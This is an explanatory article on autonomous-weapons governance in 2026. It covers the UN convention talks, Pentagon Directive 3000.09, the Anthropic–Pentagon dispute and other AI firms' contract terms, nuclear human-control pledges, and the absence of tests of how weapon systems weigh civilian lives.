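A clear majority wanted binding rules. According to Jurist, a legal news service, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states at the conference that supported negotiating a binding agreement or were open to it. Worldwide, Edwards reports, the campaign counted 130 in favour and about a dozen against. Supporters argued that the existing laws of war were not designed for automated targeting. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly had adopted a non-binding resolution on the subject, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025),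 by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions.

The United States preferred voluntary guidelines, arguing that international law already provides a framework for war. The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States proposed five more years of talks towards a non-binding agreement. Its delegate backed the convention at a preparatory meeting in September, calling it "the best and most credible forum" because it brought together the necessary experts and "all of the key countries", according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* (2026), an automatic transcript.

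Russia's objections went further. In its June paper, it called restrictions "premature" until states agree on basic terms, including the meaning of "AI". It also rejected ethics and human rights law as a basis for restrictions, and described reliability, explainability and traceability as "subjective, non-legal in nature". In an earlier submission, Russia saw no "convincing reasons" for new bans and argued that automation helps make weapons selective and accurate enough to comply with the law.

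Part of this is reasonable, since states do disagree about definitions and existing law does apply to these weapons. But a weapon can select targets accurately only if it is reliable, so Russia cannot easily cite accuracy as a reason for having no new rules while refusing to discuss reliability. The same June paper even lists greater reliability, and testing in real operating conditions, among the ways to keep weapons under human control.

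#### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The chair first proposed a two-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how that proposal was scaled back. He favours a treaty, and some of his account of the closed meetings relies on what delegates told him, but other reports describe the same result.

Russia blocked the agenda on the Monday. By Thursday evening, the main parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark text they have not agreed. Through Friday night the majority gave up one word after another, and a "protocol" became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two on Saturday morning, the text on the screen still included a proposal to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly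 objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were gone by half past three.

The final mandate is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" during 2027 and 2028. Governments will decide after the drafting whether the instrument will be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework.

Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, defended this as a "significant step forward", while the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. The wording does go further than the previous mandate, which was to "consider and formulate" only "a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025). The experts must now try to write the instrument itself. But in 2028, Russia or the United States can still block any version it dislikes.

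Løvold concludes that supporters will have to pursue a treaty on autonomous weapons outside the convention. The bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions were both negotiated that way, and neither Russia nor the United States joined them. Such a treaty would probably bind many countries that have no autonomous weapons but few of those developing them.

### The Pentagon's own rules

Directive 3000.09 binds only the US Defense Department. Its central requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force, but it does not specify what level is appropriate. That may depend on the weapon and the circumstances, so an operator may have to approve each shot from one weapon but only choose the target area for another.

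The directive is more specific about approval. Unless an autonomous weapon falls under an exemption, two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it before formal development begins. The vice chairman and two under secretaries must approve it again before the forces use it. The deputy secretary can waive the review if the military need is urgent. One exemption covers supervised weapons that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks, such as the Phalanx.

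Before using a weapon, the department must test it under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must stay within the area and time its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask an operator for instructions. Engineers must test it again after significant changes to its software. These rules are a sensible response to the kind of fault that killed three airmen in 2003. Their weakness is that they judge a weapon by what its designers and commanders intended. A weapon would pass if it faithfully applied its commander's threshold, even if that threshold gave civilian deaths too little weight.

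In 2026 the Congressional Research Service still described the January 2023 version of the directive as current policy, though specialists were debating whether its definitions needed an overhaul. The defense secretary can revise the directive without a vote in Congress, but a law passed in 2023 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of changes. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth changed a related policy in January 2026, when he ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into the department's AI contracts. The order led to a confrontation with one of the department's suppliers.

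### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic had sold Claude to the US military on terms that barred its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop both restrictions. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, refused on 26 February 2026.

Amodei's objection was narrower than the Red Cross's. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be essential to national defence, but argued that today's most advanced AI models are not reliable enough to run them. He offered to help the Pentagon improve the models' reliability. His objection would no longer apply if the models became reliable enough, whereas an objection based on human dignity still would.

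The Pentagon replied that it did not want weapons that operated without human involvement, but it objected to a private company deciding which lawful operations the military could carry out. There is a serious democratic argument for that objection, because voters can remove a government but not Anthropic's management. But a company that doubts its product is safe for some purpose would normally be free not to sell it for that use.

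On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. The label exists mainly to keep out suppliers that an enemy could use for sabotage or spying. The government relied on two laws for the designations, and Anthropic challenged them in two courts.

In August a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The Next Web reported that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case.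 The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

The majority's reasoning is awkward for anyone worried about a system with the wrong values, because a developer that can change a model after selling it could sabotage an army in the middle of a war but could also correct a dangerous fault that it discovers only after the sale. An army can reasonably refuse to let a supplier make such changes alone, but then it needs its own people who can find and correct the fault.

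#### What other companies accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's announcement. The agreement allows all lawful uses, but bars OpenAI's system from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI also said its models would run only in data centres, not on drones, and that the contract would hold the Pentagon to the rules in force at signing.

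The clause on weapons excludes less than it appears to, because the main policy it refers to, Directive 3000.09, lets senior officials approve a weapon that can fire without a person approving each attack. The restriction to data centres may matter more in practice, but a model in a data centre can still choose targets for drones that have a radio link.

Elon Musk's xAI accepted all lawful uses of its AI, according to Axios. The Information reported in April 2026 that Google had too. Google's contract reportedly said its AI should not be used for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gave the company no veto over lawful operations.

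The differences between these companies matter less than the customer's ability to choose among them. A supplier's refusal can delay an army, and it shows the public that the people who built a model don't trust it with a weapon. But it can't stop an army that has other suppliers or downloads a publicly released model.

### Promises about nuclear weapons

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised, in varying terms, that only people will decide whether to launch a nuclear attack. Jensen and colleagues list them as the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India and Pakistan. The other two are North Korea and Israel, which has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons.

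The pledges are political, and no inspectors check whether governments keep them. Governments have better reasons to keep them than most promises about weapons, since no leader gains from a computer that could start a nuclear war by mistake. But the pledges cover only the final decision, not the software that detects an attack or recommends a response. A president with ten minutes to decide might keep the pledge and still rely almost entirely on a machine's assessment.

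The same governments have been less willing to endorse wider rules. In 2025 Mexico proposed a non-binding UN resolution on the risks of integrating AI into the command and control of nuclear weapons. A General Assembly committee adopted it by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, four of the seven governments that promise human control, voted against it. Their votes did not cancel their pledges, though the resolution covered systems that would inform that control.

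### Does any rule require a test of how a system weighs lives?

No published rule explicitly limits how these machines value human lives. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a legal review of new weapons but doesn't prescribe any tests, and the Red Cross's proposal concerns predictability and the choice of targets. A perfectly predictable weapon could still give the lives of one country's people half the weight of another's.

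Directive 3000.09 comes closest to regulating how weapons value different people's lives. It requires weapons that use AI to follow the Pentagon's ethical principles, one of which is to take deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias. A conscientious tester could interpret this to include bias against bystanders of a particular nationality. But the principle doesn't specify a method or a limit, and it doesn't cover bias that commanders intend. The European Union's AI Act has detailed requirements on bias for high-risk civilian software, such as programs that sort job applicants, but exempts systems used only for military purposes.

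The gap exists partly because governments have not agreed on the right answer. Jensen and colleagues had a similar problem when they tested advice on nuclear policy, which has no answer key. Tests like theirs can show how a model behaves, but people still have to decide whether that behaviour is acceptable.

Officers could test whether a model treats civilians equally by changing only the bystanders' nationality in a set of proposed strikes and checking whether its advice changes. The law protects civilians on both sides, so a consistent difference would need a very good explanation. Testing how many civilian deaths the model accepts for each target would be harder, because the army would first have to state how many it accepts itself.

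A government could add both tests to its own weapons reviews without waiting for the talks in Geneva. It could keep the results secret, so Turkey's objection to sharing source code and training data would not apply. But then the public could not check whether the army had corrected a biased model or used it anyway.
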